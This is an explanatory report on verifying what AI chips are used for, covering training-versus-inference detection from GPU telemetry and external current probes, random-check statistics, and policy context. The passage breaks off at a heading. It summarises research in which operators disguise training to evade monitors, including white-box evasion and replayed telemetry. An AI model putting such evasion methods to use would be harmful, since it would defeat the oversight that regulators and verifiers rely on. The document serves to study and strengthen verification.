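# Verifying what AI chips are used for: training or inference, the scale of a run, and whether the declared model ran

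## What is to be verified, and why is it hard to see?

Verifying AI chip use means having an outside party check what the owner or renter of AI chips claims to have done with them. AI chips are processors specialized for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, and large data centers hold thousands of them. Companies use them mainly for training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference runs a model with fixed weights, for instance to answer a user's question. An outsider may want to know which of the two a data center is doing, how large a training run was, or whether the model that ran is the one the company declared. A government gains little from a limit on training, or a requirement to test models before release, if it cannot tell whether companies and other states comply.

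### What a chip does in training and in inference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass of training, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers, from first to last, and predict the next token at every position. In the backward pass, they measure how far off the predictions were and work back through the layers to compute the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the error. In the optimizer update, they use the gradients to shift every weight slightly before the next batch begins. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times on hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to pool their gradients as they go.

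Inference uses only forward passes. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in one pass and store intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. During decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the weights, but because of the cache, the chips don't have to process the prompt again.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. In both prefill and decoding, a forward pass uses each of the model's N parameters (its weights) in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 2N FLOP. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on reading electrocardiograms, adds a term for attention, the operation by which each token draws on the tokens before it. For a model with L layers and a hidden dimension d, attention for one generated token takes roughly 4Ld FLOP times the number of tokens already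 in the context. In a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192, attention adds less than 4% to the 2N at a context of 2,000 tokens, so 2N is a good estimate for short contexts. Attention exceeds 2N beyond about 53,000 tokens, which makes 2N alone a poor estimate for very long contexts.

The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because it computes gradients with respect to both the activations (the values that pass between layers) and the weights, and each of these computations is about as large as the forward pass (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Training therefore takes 2N + 4N = 6N FLOP per token, and a run over D tokens takes about 6ND. The optimizer update adds little because it happens once per batch, not once per token. The convention goes back to a 2020 paper by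 Kaplan and colleagues. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) adopts it but notes that the actual compute varies with the implementation. For models that use only part of their weights for each token, N is the number of active parameters, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

The 70-billion-parameter model therefore uses 140 billion FLOP per token in inference and 420 billion in training. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also enough to run inference on 45 trillion tokens. Someone who knew only the total FLOP could not tell which had happened.

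Training and inference are hard to tell apart largely because they run on the same chips and consist mostly of the same matrix multiplications. The forward pass of training is nearly identical to prefill. Training differs in that the chips hold gradients and optimizer data in memory, exchange large volumes of data with one another, and repeat a regular cycle. But an outsider sees these differences only indirectly, through power draw or network traffic, and an operator under suspicion can shape them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would likely be difficult to classify chip activity from non-invasive measures such as power consumption when the opponent is a well-resourced state. They thought temporary access to the code might make it feasible, since the verifier would then have correctly labeled examples to compare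 against.

Different kinds of training are even harder to tell apart. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Companies guard their code and data most closely. An outsider also can't learn much by examining the products a company sells, because this misses every model the company keeps to itself, and a dishonest company might recognize the test and tailor its answers.

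### Three claims that a verifier may check

The operator is the party that runs the chips and makes claims about their use. The verifier is the party that checks those claims without trusting the operator. (Papers with a background in cryptography call the operator the "Prover".) A workload is a computing job on one or more chips. Operators make three kinds of claims about their workloads, and people debating verification often conflate them.

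One claim to verify is about the type of workload, namely that the chips ran inference and did not train. Even if a sensor shows beyond doubt that 5,000 chips in one building were training for a month, the verifier still does not know the scale of the run. The chips may have trained forty small models, or they may have done part of one very large run shared with other buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider this last possibility a serious problem for any rule that exempts small facilities, because several sites of about that size could use distributed training to carry out a large run together.

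A claim about scale concerns the total computation used to train a model, say 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even confirming that number exactly would not show which model was trained. An operator could declare a general-purpose chatbot but use the same number of operations to train a model of the same size on data about software exploits.

Claims about identity are claims that a particular model produced certain outputs, or that a particular run, with its declared data and code, produced certain weights. Suppose a verifier samples a thousand answers from a company's chat service and confirms that the declared model generated all of them. This shows that the chips behind those answers did inference with the right model, but it doesn't show what the other chips in the same hall were doing, and one of them might be training. It also doesn't show how much computation went into the model before the company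 deployed it.

The three claims require different evidence. Physical measurements can help distinguish training from inference and, to some extent, estimate the scale of a run, but they can hardly tell apart two models of the same shape. Repeating part of a computation gives strong evidence of which model ran, but only for computations the operator submits for checking.

### What the operator controls

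How far a verifier can trust a piece of evidence depends on who had their hands on it, and that differs greatly between settings.

A cloud customer controls the least. The customer chooses the software and data, but the cloud provider owns the chips, power meters and network switches and can read the meters without the customer's help. The provider can act as the verifier or report to one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before granting access to the chips. The customer's one protection is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that encrypts a job while it runs and exists largely so that customers can keep their computations from the provider.

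A data-center owner who faces a regulator controls the chips, racks, meters and staff. A cloud provider could take a power reading at face value, but the regulator gets that reading from the party it is examining. The regulator can, however, use the law to demand records, send inspectors and, as Shavit notes, impose civil and criminal penalties. It may also be able to rely on the chip manufacturer, which normally decides what basic software a chip will accept.

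Little of this support remains between rival states. A state can direct the companies on its territory, and it may have hackers and influence over suppliers that no company has. Its rival has to assume that chips could contain backdoors and that employees could be lying under orders. The state being monitored has reason for suspicion too, since a rival's monitoring device would be a good place to hide a spying device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) responds to this mutual distrust with a design for a network monitor in which no single processor needs the trust of both sides.

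Shavit models the opponent as a "covert adversary", who would gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if they can still appear compliant. This model fits all three settings reasonably well. An operator who openly refused inspection would pose a political problem rather than a detection problem, because the refusal would be obvious.

These settings explain some of the disagreement about whether verification is feasible. A brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the allocation of compute between training and inference as verifiable today or in the near future. It also reports that experts disagree widely about hardware-based verification between states. Some expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it impossible. Results for a cooperative company do not carry over to a hostile government, or the reverse.

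### Declared and undeclared use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two checks, a division that much later work has adopted. Operators first declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they use them for, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier then checks that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. If both checks succeed, all large-scale use complies.

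Verifying declared use and detecting undeclared use each involve two tasks. For declared use, the verifier has to establish that the training or inference took place as described. It also has to test the declared models and data against the rules, because an accurate declaration can still reveal a violation, as when an operator truthfully lists training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. Undeclared use can happen on known chips between declared jobs, or in a cluster the verifier does not know about. Evidence about the type, scale and identity of workloads helps with two of these four tasks, checking that declarations are accurate and finding undeclared work on known chips. Finding hidden clusters depends mostly on tracking chips through the supply chain and on intelligence work.

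Baker and colleagues conclude that a violator needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If a verifier would catch a false declaration 99 times in 100 but an undeclared job only 30 times in 100, the chance of catching a careful violator is about 30%, and further effort on checking declarations is wasted. The exception is that a violator might combine small violations that fall under different checks, running part of a job in the gaps of a declared cluster and part in a hidden one. To guard against this, they suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the level that the overall rule permits.

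Ruling out undeclared use is probably harder than confirming declared use. An operator can support a declaration with existing evidence, such as stored weights or logs, but the only general way to show that nothing else ran is to account for all the computation the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space and are easy to hide. They also restrict their aim to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. Methods that rely on samples and approximations may be unable to distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

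### Commitments, errors and random checks

A verifier cannot watch every job as it happens, and the operator would not want it to. The common solution is for the operator to commit to its records now and for the verifier to examine some of them later. The operator (or a device on the operator's cables) computes a hash of each record and gives it to the verifier as a commitment. The hash is a short string that would be very different if the record were changed at all. It does not reveal the record, as long as the record includes enough randomness to prevent anyone from guessing it. If the verifier later demands the record, the operator must produce one with the same hash, and there is no known practical way to forge a different record that has it.

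A commitment keeps a record from changing, but it doesn't make the record true, because an operator can commit to a false record from the start. It therefore matters who computes the hash and from what data. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, devices on the cables hash all the traffic that enters and leaves the data center, so the operator is committed to what actually passed through the cables rather than to a description of it. The operator stores the traffic, and the verifier can later challenge any hash and have the matching data checked in a secure facility.

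A check can raise a false alarm, which accuses an honest operator, or miss a violation. With most detectors, the verifier can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Because violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 honest jobs and one secret training job, and a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%. The verifier will face about 100 false alarms and probably one true alarm. Inspectors can use such a detector to decide where to look, but its alarms cannot support an accusation. Baker and colleagues therefore list responses to ambiguous findings that escalate from a request for clarification, through focused investigation and more intrusive measures, to temporary pauses of a cluster and partial penalties.

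When records exist and a check on any one of them is reliable, the verifier does not have to check them all. Let p be the fraction of bad records. One random check has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a good record, and k independent checks have a chance of (1 − p)^k of all doing so. The chance of catching at least one bad record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a verifier who makes 3,200 checks when 0.1% of records are bad. The chance that every check misses the bad records is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier catches the operator with a probability of 96%. This probability doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for ten billion records as for a million. Smaller violations require more checks. If only 0.01% of records are bad, the same 3,200 checks succeed just 27% of the time. An operator with 100,000 chips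 who passes off the work of 5,000 of them as something else has to falsify about 5% of the records, if each record represents an equal amount of computation, and the verifier would need only 62 checks to have the same 96% chance of catching it.

The formula holds only under three conditions, all of which an operator will try to break. The operator must not be able to predict which records the verifier will choose. A check on a bad record must expose it; if it does so only half the time, the 96% falls to 80%. The bad work must also have left a record, and undeclared work may not have.

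Repeated checks also make it more likely that an honest operator will be falsely accused. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an operator with perfect records who undergoes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of at least one false accusation. To keep that chance below 1%, the false-alarm rate of a single check has to be about three in a million. Exact comparisons of numbers can plausibly reach such a rate, but it would be very hard to reach with statistical analysis of a power trace.

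### Proposals since 2023, and the law so far

Detailed proposals to verify limits on training date from 2023, when Shavit described a scheme that combined logs on the chips with inspections. Scher and Thiergart followed in 2024 and Baker and colleagues in 2025, all with agreements between states in mind. In 2026 the demand also came from employees of AI companies, 1,171 of whom signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but did not ask for a pause, and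 that some of them doubted that deliberate pacing would do more good than harm.

OpenAI responded that it hoped to contribute to such work under US government leadership, and Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for tools (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favor of a slower pace, and other company leaders joined him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). If any of these companies slowed down, it could not currently prove this to a competitor, let alone a foreign government.

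As of late November 2026, no law or international agreement appears to require an operator to prove by technical means what its chips computed. Laws that impose duties based on the amount of computation in a training run, such as the EU's AI Act, rely on the developer's own figure. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically obliges AI companies to report even safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that the White House accord with AI companies does not require reports to regulators either. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, their presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but this agreement does not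 cover training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The closest thing to a legal check on chip use is a US export rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), released in mid-November. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak chip speed. That is the capacity of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold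 depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it can use. What the customer computes matters only for an exemption covering "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media. But suppliers comply by collecting records of who owns and controls a data center's customers. Those records would be the same if a Chinese-owned customer claimed to run a recommender system but trained a language model, which the exemption does not cover.

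## Can a chip's own telemetry show that it is training a model?

The most common AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which constantly measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use. These readings are called telemetry, and data-center staff use them to find overheating or idle hardware. On Nvidia's GPUs, software on the host (the server that houses the GPU) can request them through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML) without measurably slowing the job. The readings contain no weights, data or code, so an operator discloses little by sharing them. They reveal training very reliably when nobody has tried to disguise it, but the results for disguised training are more mixed. In both cases, the verifier needs some assurance that the readings are genuine.

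### What each reading measures

The main experiment on this question uses nine readings: memory used, power draw, temperature, two utilization percentages, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the GPU and its host.

Training needs much more memory than inference with the same model. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, whereas inference typically uses two. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes up about 112 GB in training and 14 GB in inference, before counting activations or the KV cache. But nearly full memory is weak evidence of training, because the verifier usually doesn't know the model's size and serving software often reserves most of the free memory for the KV cache at startup. The way memory fills up can be more informative, since memory use in training tends to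 rise over the first few steps and then stay steady.

A chip's power draw depends on what limits its speed at each moment. In prefill and in the forward and backward passes of training, the arithmetic units are busy nearly all the time, and power is high. In decoding, they spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and power is lower. Power also dips once per batch in training, because the optimizer update does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current into a GPU from outside and found that this update makes training stand out the most. Long stretches of high power with regular dips suggest training, while power that rises and falls with users' requests suggests inference. Temperature follows power with a delay, and the clock of the arithmetic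 units slows when the chip reaches its power or heat limit, so temperature and clock readings mostly confirm the power reading.

The utilization percentages are less useful than their names suggest. NVML's "GPU utilization" is the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, so a GPU that slowly decodes a single answer can show 100% while running far below its peak arithmetic rate. PCIe traffic is a weak signal for language models because text takes up very little space in both training and inference. It is more useful for images, or when several GPUs have no faster link between them.

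No single level of chip activity separates training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it moves to or from memory. They ran 286 configurations without any training on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prefill matched that range almost exactly, and image classifiers entered it once they processed large enough batches. This is why detectors look for patterns over time. Readings taken once per second can trace only cycles longer than two seconds, but a small model may need only a fraction of a second per batch.

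### What traffic between chips adds

The chips in a large training run exchange data over NVLink within a server and over a network such as InfiniBand between servers. In data-parallel training, each chip (or group of chips) holds a copy of the model, computes gradients on its share of the batch and combines them with the other copies' gradients before the optimizer updates the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the gradients take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the chips exchange them for every batch. In fully sharded training, each chip stores only a slice of the model, so the chips must also gather the missing weights during the forward and backward passes (all-gather), then sum the gradients and send each chip its slice of the result (reduce-scatter).

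Inference on several chips also produces traffic between them. Chips that split each layer typically combine their partial results twice per layer. With 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192, this comes to about 2.6 MB per token, sent in small exchanges as each token is processed. A busy service can generate a lot of this traffic, so high volume alone is weak evidence of training. A huge burst that recurs with every batch is harder to explain as inference.

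Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognize all-gather and reduce-scatter traffic over NVLink. But their nine readings don't include NVLink traffic, which they list elsewhere in the paper as an additional signal that a monitor could collect. The classifier more likely picked up indirect effects, such as dips in power while chips wait for one another. They also ran each experiment on a single server, with up to eight GPUs. Traffic between thousands of chips would plausibly make training even easier to detect, but they did not test this.

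### Detecting training that nobody disguises

Computing centers first classified jobs from telemetry to use their hardware better. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released labeled records of 3,430 jobs from a cluster of Nvidia V100 GPUs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, with readings from seven sensors for utilization, memory, temperature and power. Their best method compressed a minute of readings into 28 numbers that described how much each sensor's readings varied and how the sensors varied together. It identified which of 26 neural networks was running with 93.02% accuracy when the minute came from the middle of the job, but only 81.80% when it was the first minute, perhaps because jobs load their data in much the same way whatever the network. One job could supply records from several GPUs, so some test records may have had near-copies in the training data,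 which would inflate these accuracy figures.

The MIT study showed that training jobs for networks with different architectures leave different traces. It is sometimes cited as evidence that telemetry distinguishes AI from other computing, but all of its jobs were AI training.

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the A100, H100, H200 and B200 used in large data centers, and recorded the nine readings once a second. Of these jobs, 867 trained a model, 352 did inference, and 185 did something else, such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining or video rendering. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs. The researchers disguised 421 of the training jobs. All the jobs together took about 65 hours, so the average run lasted less than three minutes.

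They cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and computed 166 features for each window. Most are statistics such as the mean, spread and percentiles, with 13 for each reading. Others measure change over time: how closely power, memory and utilization match their own values from 1 to 20 seconds earlier, whether power has a regular rhythm, how steeply memory use climbs, and how often the chip idles. The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies the window through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, and the combined results give an estimated probability that the window contains training. Logistic regression, which weights the features and adds them up, reached only 89.8% accuracy with the same data, so combinations of features evidently carry much of the information.

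The version of the classifier meant for deployment has two stages. The first uses all the features to detect whether a job is AI. The second classifies the job as training or inference without using absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, because an operator could imitate the levels of a typical inference job and the classifier might memorize the levels of particular chips.

The random forest correctly classified 98.21% of 30-second windows as training or not training. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after fitting it to the other four, so no run supplied windows for both fitting and testing. The classifier caught 98.90% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows, which contain only five readings each.

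The paper introduces the 98.2% as a baseline without adversaries, but the figure must include disguised training, mostly of kinds for which the classifier already had examples. It is based on 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised. For undisguised jobs alone, the paper reports 100% accuracy on new runs, provided that the classifier was trained on data from all nine GPU models.

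A verifier will eventually encounter a GPU model that is missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari simulated this by training a classifier on eight GPU models and testing it on the ninth. Repeating this for each model gave 100% accuracy on eight of them and above 99% on the B200. When the classifier was trained on only one model, accuracy stayed above 90% from one data-center chip to another but often fell below 50% from a consumer chip to a data-center chip. This matters little, because a regulator could collect data from many chips. A more serious limitation is that many of the same programs ran on several GPU models, so the nine-model test shows that the classifier can handle new hardware but is weaker evidence that it can handle new hardware running new software.

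A smaller study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, uses a method that needs no examples of inference. It builds a reference only from one GPU's power readings during training runs of Meta's Llama models, then measures how far any other job departs from it. Training runs of Alibaba's Qwen models were close to this reference, while inference and the training of an image classifier were further away. BERT, an older kind of language model, was near the boundary. A method like this could support a declaration that a chip trained a language model. Using it to show that a chip did not train would be riskier, because unusual training would also differ from the reference.

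### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari then repeatedly designed disguises to target the current classifier's weaknesses and retrained it on examples of those disguises, sometimes adding features. After five rounds they had 20 families of disguise. To estimate how the classifier would handle a disguise that no verifier had cataloged, they withheld each family in turn, trained on the rest and tested on the withheld family.

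| Round | Type of disguise | Detection by the previous classifier | Detection after retraining, with the tested family withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered utilization | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory, imitation of non-AI jobs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations, on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Training spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
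| 5 | White-box evasion | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier detected every disguise it had seen examples of. On unseen disguises, it averaged 95.2% over the 18 families from the first four rounds. The fifth round tested white-box evasion, in which the operator knows how the detector works. Including its two families lowers the average to 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give 98.2% as the average for unseen disguises over all 20 families. That figure is the pooled result, which describes mostly familiar jobs.

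These averages count every family equally, but a determined operator would pick the disguise that works best. Detection fell below 90% for five families, including one that kept utilization low, which was detected 59% of the time. The hardest to detect was a white-box disguise of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which the classifier caught 43% of the time. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. It adapts an existing model and can't produce a frontier model from scratch, so this gap matters most for rules that cover fine-tuning.

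Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box round a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But they have released their classifier for others to attack, so every operator would have the same advantage against a verifier who deployed it unchanged. A verifier would have to keep its own version secret or assume that the white-box results apply.

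The most encouraging result is for training spread over several GPUs, because any large run has to be spread this way. The detection rate was at least 99.6% for all four families. But all four date from the fourth round, before the evader could inspect the classifier. The disguises in every round also relied on PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. An operator who wrote custom code for the chip could reshape individual computations, and nobody yet knows how well the classifier would work against such disguises. They would also slow the training down, by an amount that depends on the method.

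### Three times the energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari expect power readings to become more important as other features fail, because they consider the energy needed for training a physical constraint. Training takes three times as much computation per token as inference and so, they argue, three times as much energy. An operator can spread this energy use over time or reduce it by training less, but cannot avoid it.

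To use the ratio, a verifier has to know how many tokens the chip processed, which telemetry doesn't record. Even if the ratio holds, an energy total, like a FLOP total, is as consistent with training on one billion tokens as with inference on three billion. An operator who trained on one billion tokens could declare inference on three billion and pass, unless someone checked the token count separately. The "cumulative energy" feature that Rahman and Tajdari added in the third round doesn't solve this, because it is average power multiplied by time and contains no information about tokens.

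The ratio also holds better for computation than for energy. In decoding, the chip has to read all the weights from memory for each pass. For 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 140 GB, which takes 42 milliseconds of chip time at an H100's speed of about 3.35 TB per second. If the pass serves one user, it produces only one token. In training, an H100 that achieves 40% of its peak rate needs only about 1 millisecond per token. Decoding for one user therefore occupies the chip about 40 times as long per token, and while the chip draws less power, it doesn't draw 40 times less. If 64 users share each pass, the time drops to about 0.7 milliseconds per token, before counting the KV cache. Inference can therefore use well above or below the energy per token that training does, depending on how many requests the operator handles together.

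Ordinary inference tends to draw less power than training. Rahman and Tajdari cite POLCA, a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure cloud that found this in practice. But an operator can change this pattern. Energy measurements become useful when the verifier has a trustworthy token count and knows the model's size and how the operator batches requests. Energy use far above what the declared inference needs would then be a reason to investigate.

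The telemetry would still have to be accurate. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% only for power readings on two old generations of chips, Fermi and Kepler, and gives none for the total-energy counter on the A100's processor. Across 100,000 chips, a consistent 5% error would equal the power consumption of 5,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari checked their own readings on a desktop computer with a plug-in power meter. In undisguised jobs, each additional watt that the GPU reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall. The meter also measured extra power use that the GPU's readings missed. Four kinds of disguise made the computer's main processor work hard, and everything except the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts instead of the usual 68 to 80.

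### False alarms across 100,000 chips

With a false-positive rate of 3.06% per 30-second window, a company running only inference on 100,000 chips would set off about 3,060 false alarms in each window. A day has 2,880 windows, so the daily total would be about 8.8 million.

If each window were an independent trial, requiring repeated alarms would quickly reduce the number of false alarms. A rule that required two alarms in a row would flag 94 of the 100,000 chips at a given moment, and a rule that required three would flag about 3. The verifier could also count alarms over an hour, or 120 windows, and act only if a chip had at least 24. An honest chip would average fewer than four alarms and have less than a one in a hundred billion chance of reaching 24. A chip using the disguise that is hardest to detect, which is caught in 43% of windows, would average about 52 alarms and have less than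 a one in a million chance of staying under 24.

But consecutive windows usually come from the same job, so a service that looks like training now will probably still look like it a minute later. In the extreme case, the classifier always misreads a few kinds of honest job and never misreads any other. The same 3,060 chips would then raise an alarm in every window, and checking more windows would clear none of them. Rahman and Tajdari give one false-positive rate for inference and non-AI jobs together, from 537 runs without training. That rate could come from about 16 runs that the classifier misread from start to finish, or from brief errors scattered over all 537. The 43% is ambiguous in the same way. Every disguised job might set off an alarm in nearly half of its windows, or more than half of such jobs might never set one off.

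The verifier could also set a stricter threshold, so that the classifier raises an alarm only when it estimates a higher probability of training. Cutting false alarms from 3,060 per window to 10 would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about a three-hundredth of the present rate. A stricter threshold would detect less training, though Rahman and Tajdari don't say how much less. Their data also could not establish a rate that low, because even if a stricter classifier made no mistakes in 537 independent runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

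The data also contain no inference service with many simultaneous users, which is what most of the 100,000 chips would be running. The real false-positive rate might be higher or lower than 3.06%, and finding out requires measuring it on such services. If errors cluster by job, the verifier would have fewer cases to investigate. A service that runs on 3,000 chips and constantly looks like training would be one case rather than 3,000, and inspectors could examine it closely once and then watch for changes.

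### Other counters, and chips that nobody trusts

NVML's nine readings are among the coarsest that a GPU offers. Profilers, which programmers use to examine each small program on the chip, give far more detail. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a profiler called Nsight Compute to check a model's size without seeing its weights. The paper's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes two kinds of check on three types of GPU. One tests whether a model is at least as large as the operator claims, for instance when a customer pays for a large model but might be getting a small one. The other tests whether a model exceeds a maximum size, even if the operator splits its layers into smaller operations to hide this.

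Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of profiling in such detail at 1,200–5,300%, which would stretch an hour of inference to between 13 and 54 hours. They also report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but this can't be compared with their own 98.2% because the two systems are used to answer different questions. Wave is suited to occasional spot checks, if the operator cannot swap in another model for the check. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer part of NVML that provides more and better data than the basic readings and is still easy to use. Its counters fall between the basic readings and the profiler in detail, and should be tested separately.

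More detailed readings don't help if the operator can falsify them. A cloud customer normally can't, but a data-center owner controls the software that takes the readings and could replay the telemetry of an old inference job while training. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if hardware protects and signs the readings at the source and there is proof that the monitoring software is unaltered. Gargiulo and Kulp tried to avoid relying on the chip's own readings by measuring its supply current with an external probe. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes the same approach.

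In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that both the host and the GPU may be working against the verifier. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle containing fresh random numbers and times the correct answer, rather than requesting readings. A chip busy with other work will answer late. They designed three such puzzles to strain different parts of the GPU: a memory-heavy search for an input whose hash meets a condition; a multiplication of two large matrices, which occupies the same circuits as AI models do; and a long chain of calculations that must run in sequence. On an older T4 GPU, the hash puzzle took longer when a small language model ran alongside it, and longer still with a larger one.

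In their fourth test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and later, at unpredictable moments, requests a hash that requires reading the data in random order. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the hash takes longer because the data must cross the slower PCIe link. The difference was more than 350 milliseconds, easily enough to tell the two cases apart. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion parameters at the same time, part of the data no longer fit on the GPU, which caused a detectable delay. The memory test hardly affects power or speed, but it takes up most of the chip's memory. The three continuous puzzles leave more memory free but slow down legitimate work.

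Monfared and colleagues measured how busy a chip was or how full its memory was, and the competing jobs in their tests were all inference. Rahman and Tajdari therefore overstate the work when they describe it as research on detecting training. A chip serving users would respond as late as one that was training. The method is better suited to confirming that a chip declared idle is idle, or that most of its memory is unavailable for other work. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and report no error rates. They also accept that another GPU of the same model could respond in place of the one being tested, because their fingerprint identifies a type of chip, not an individual chip. In a hall full of identical GPUs, the verifier would have to challenge them all at once so that none was free to respond for another.

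## Can an outside sensor tell without trusting the chip?

A verifier who doubts a chip's own readings can measure the electricity flowing into it. The verifier's sensor sits on the supply cable, so the operator's software cannot falsify or replay its output. But the operator still controls what the chip runs and can try to vary its current in ways that mislead the verifier. In two experiments from the autumn of 2026, each on a single GPU, such a sensor detected nearly all training, including most of the training that researchers had disguised. Both detectors learned from recordings of undisguised workloads, and many of their potential errors originate in those recordings.

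### What a current probe measures

Both experiments used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire that closes around a cable without cutting it. A change in the cable's current changes its magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil proportional to how fast the current is changing. Adding up this voltage over time recovers the current. A steady current induces no voltage. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200 registers only variations between 34 Hz (34 cycles per second) and 30 MHz.

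The probe can't directly register a training cycle that takes about a second, but the detectors can detect it through a fast ripple in the chip's current. The strength of this ripple depends on what the chip is doing. The detectors compute the ripple's average size in each 2-millisecond slice, and the result, called the envelope, rises and falls with the training cycle.

The probe also misses the current that the GPU draws through its slot on the server's circuit board. It measures current but not voltage, so its readings aren't power readings. It provides only one kind of reading, while telemetry provides nine, but it takes that reading about 10 million times a second.

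That speed matters because the power dip during the optimizer update can be very short. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 128 GB in memory during training, and an H200, which can read about 4.8 TB per second, needs at least 27 milliseconds to read it once. Telemetry taken once a second blurs such a short dip into the average, while the probe samples it about 270,000 times. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update was quieter than the forward and backward passes and had a different mix of frequencies, with the clearest differences below 200 Hz. Almost all of the signal lay below 20 kHz, so they could discard most of the samples. Their classifier was still right 94.6% of the time with only 38,000 samples a second, which suggests that a verifier could use fairly cheap electronics.

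### Recognizing training in five seconds

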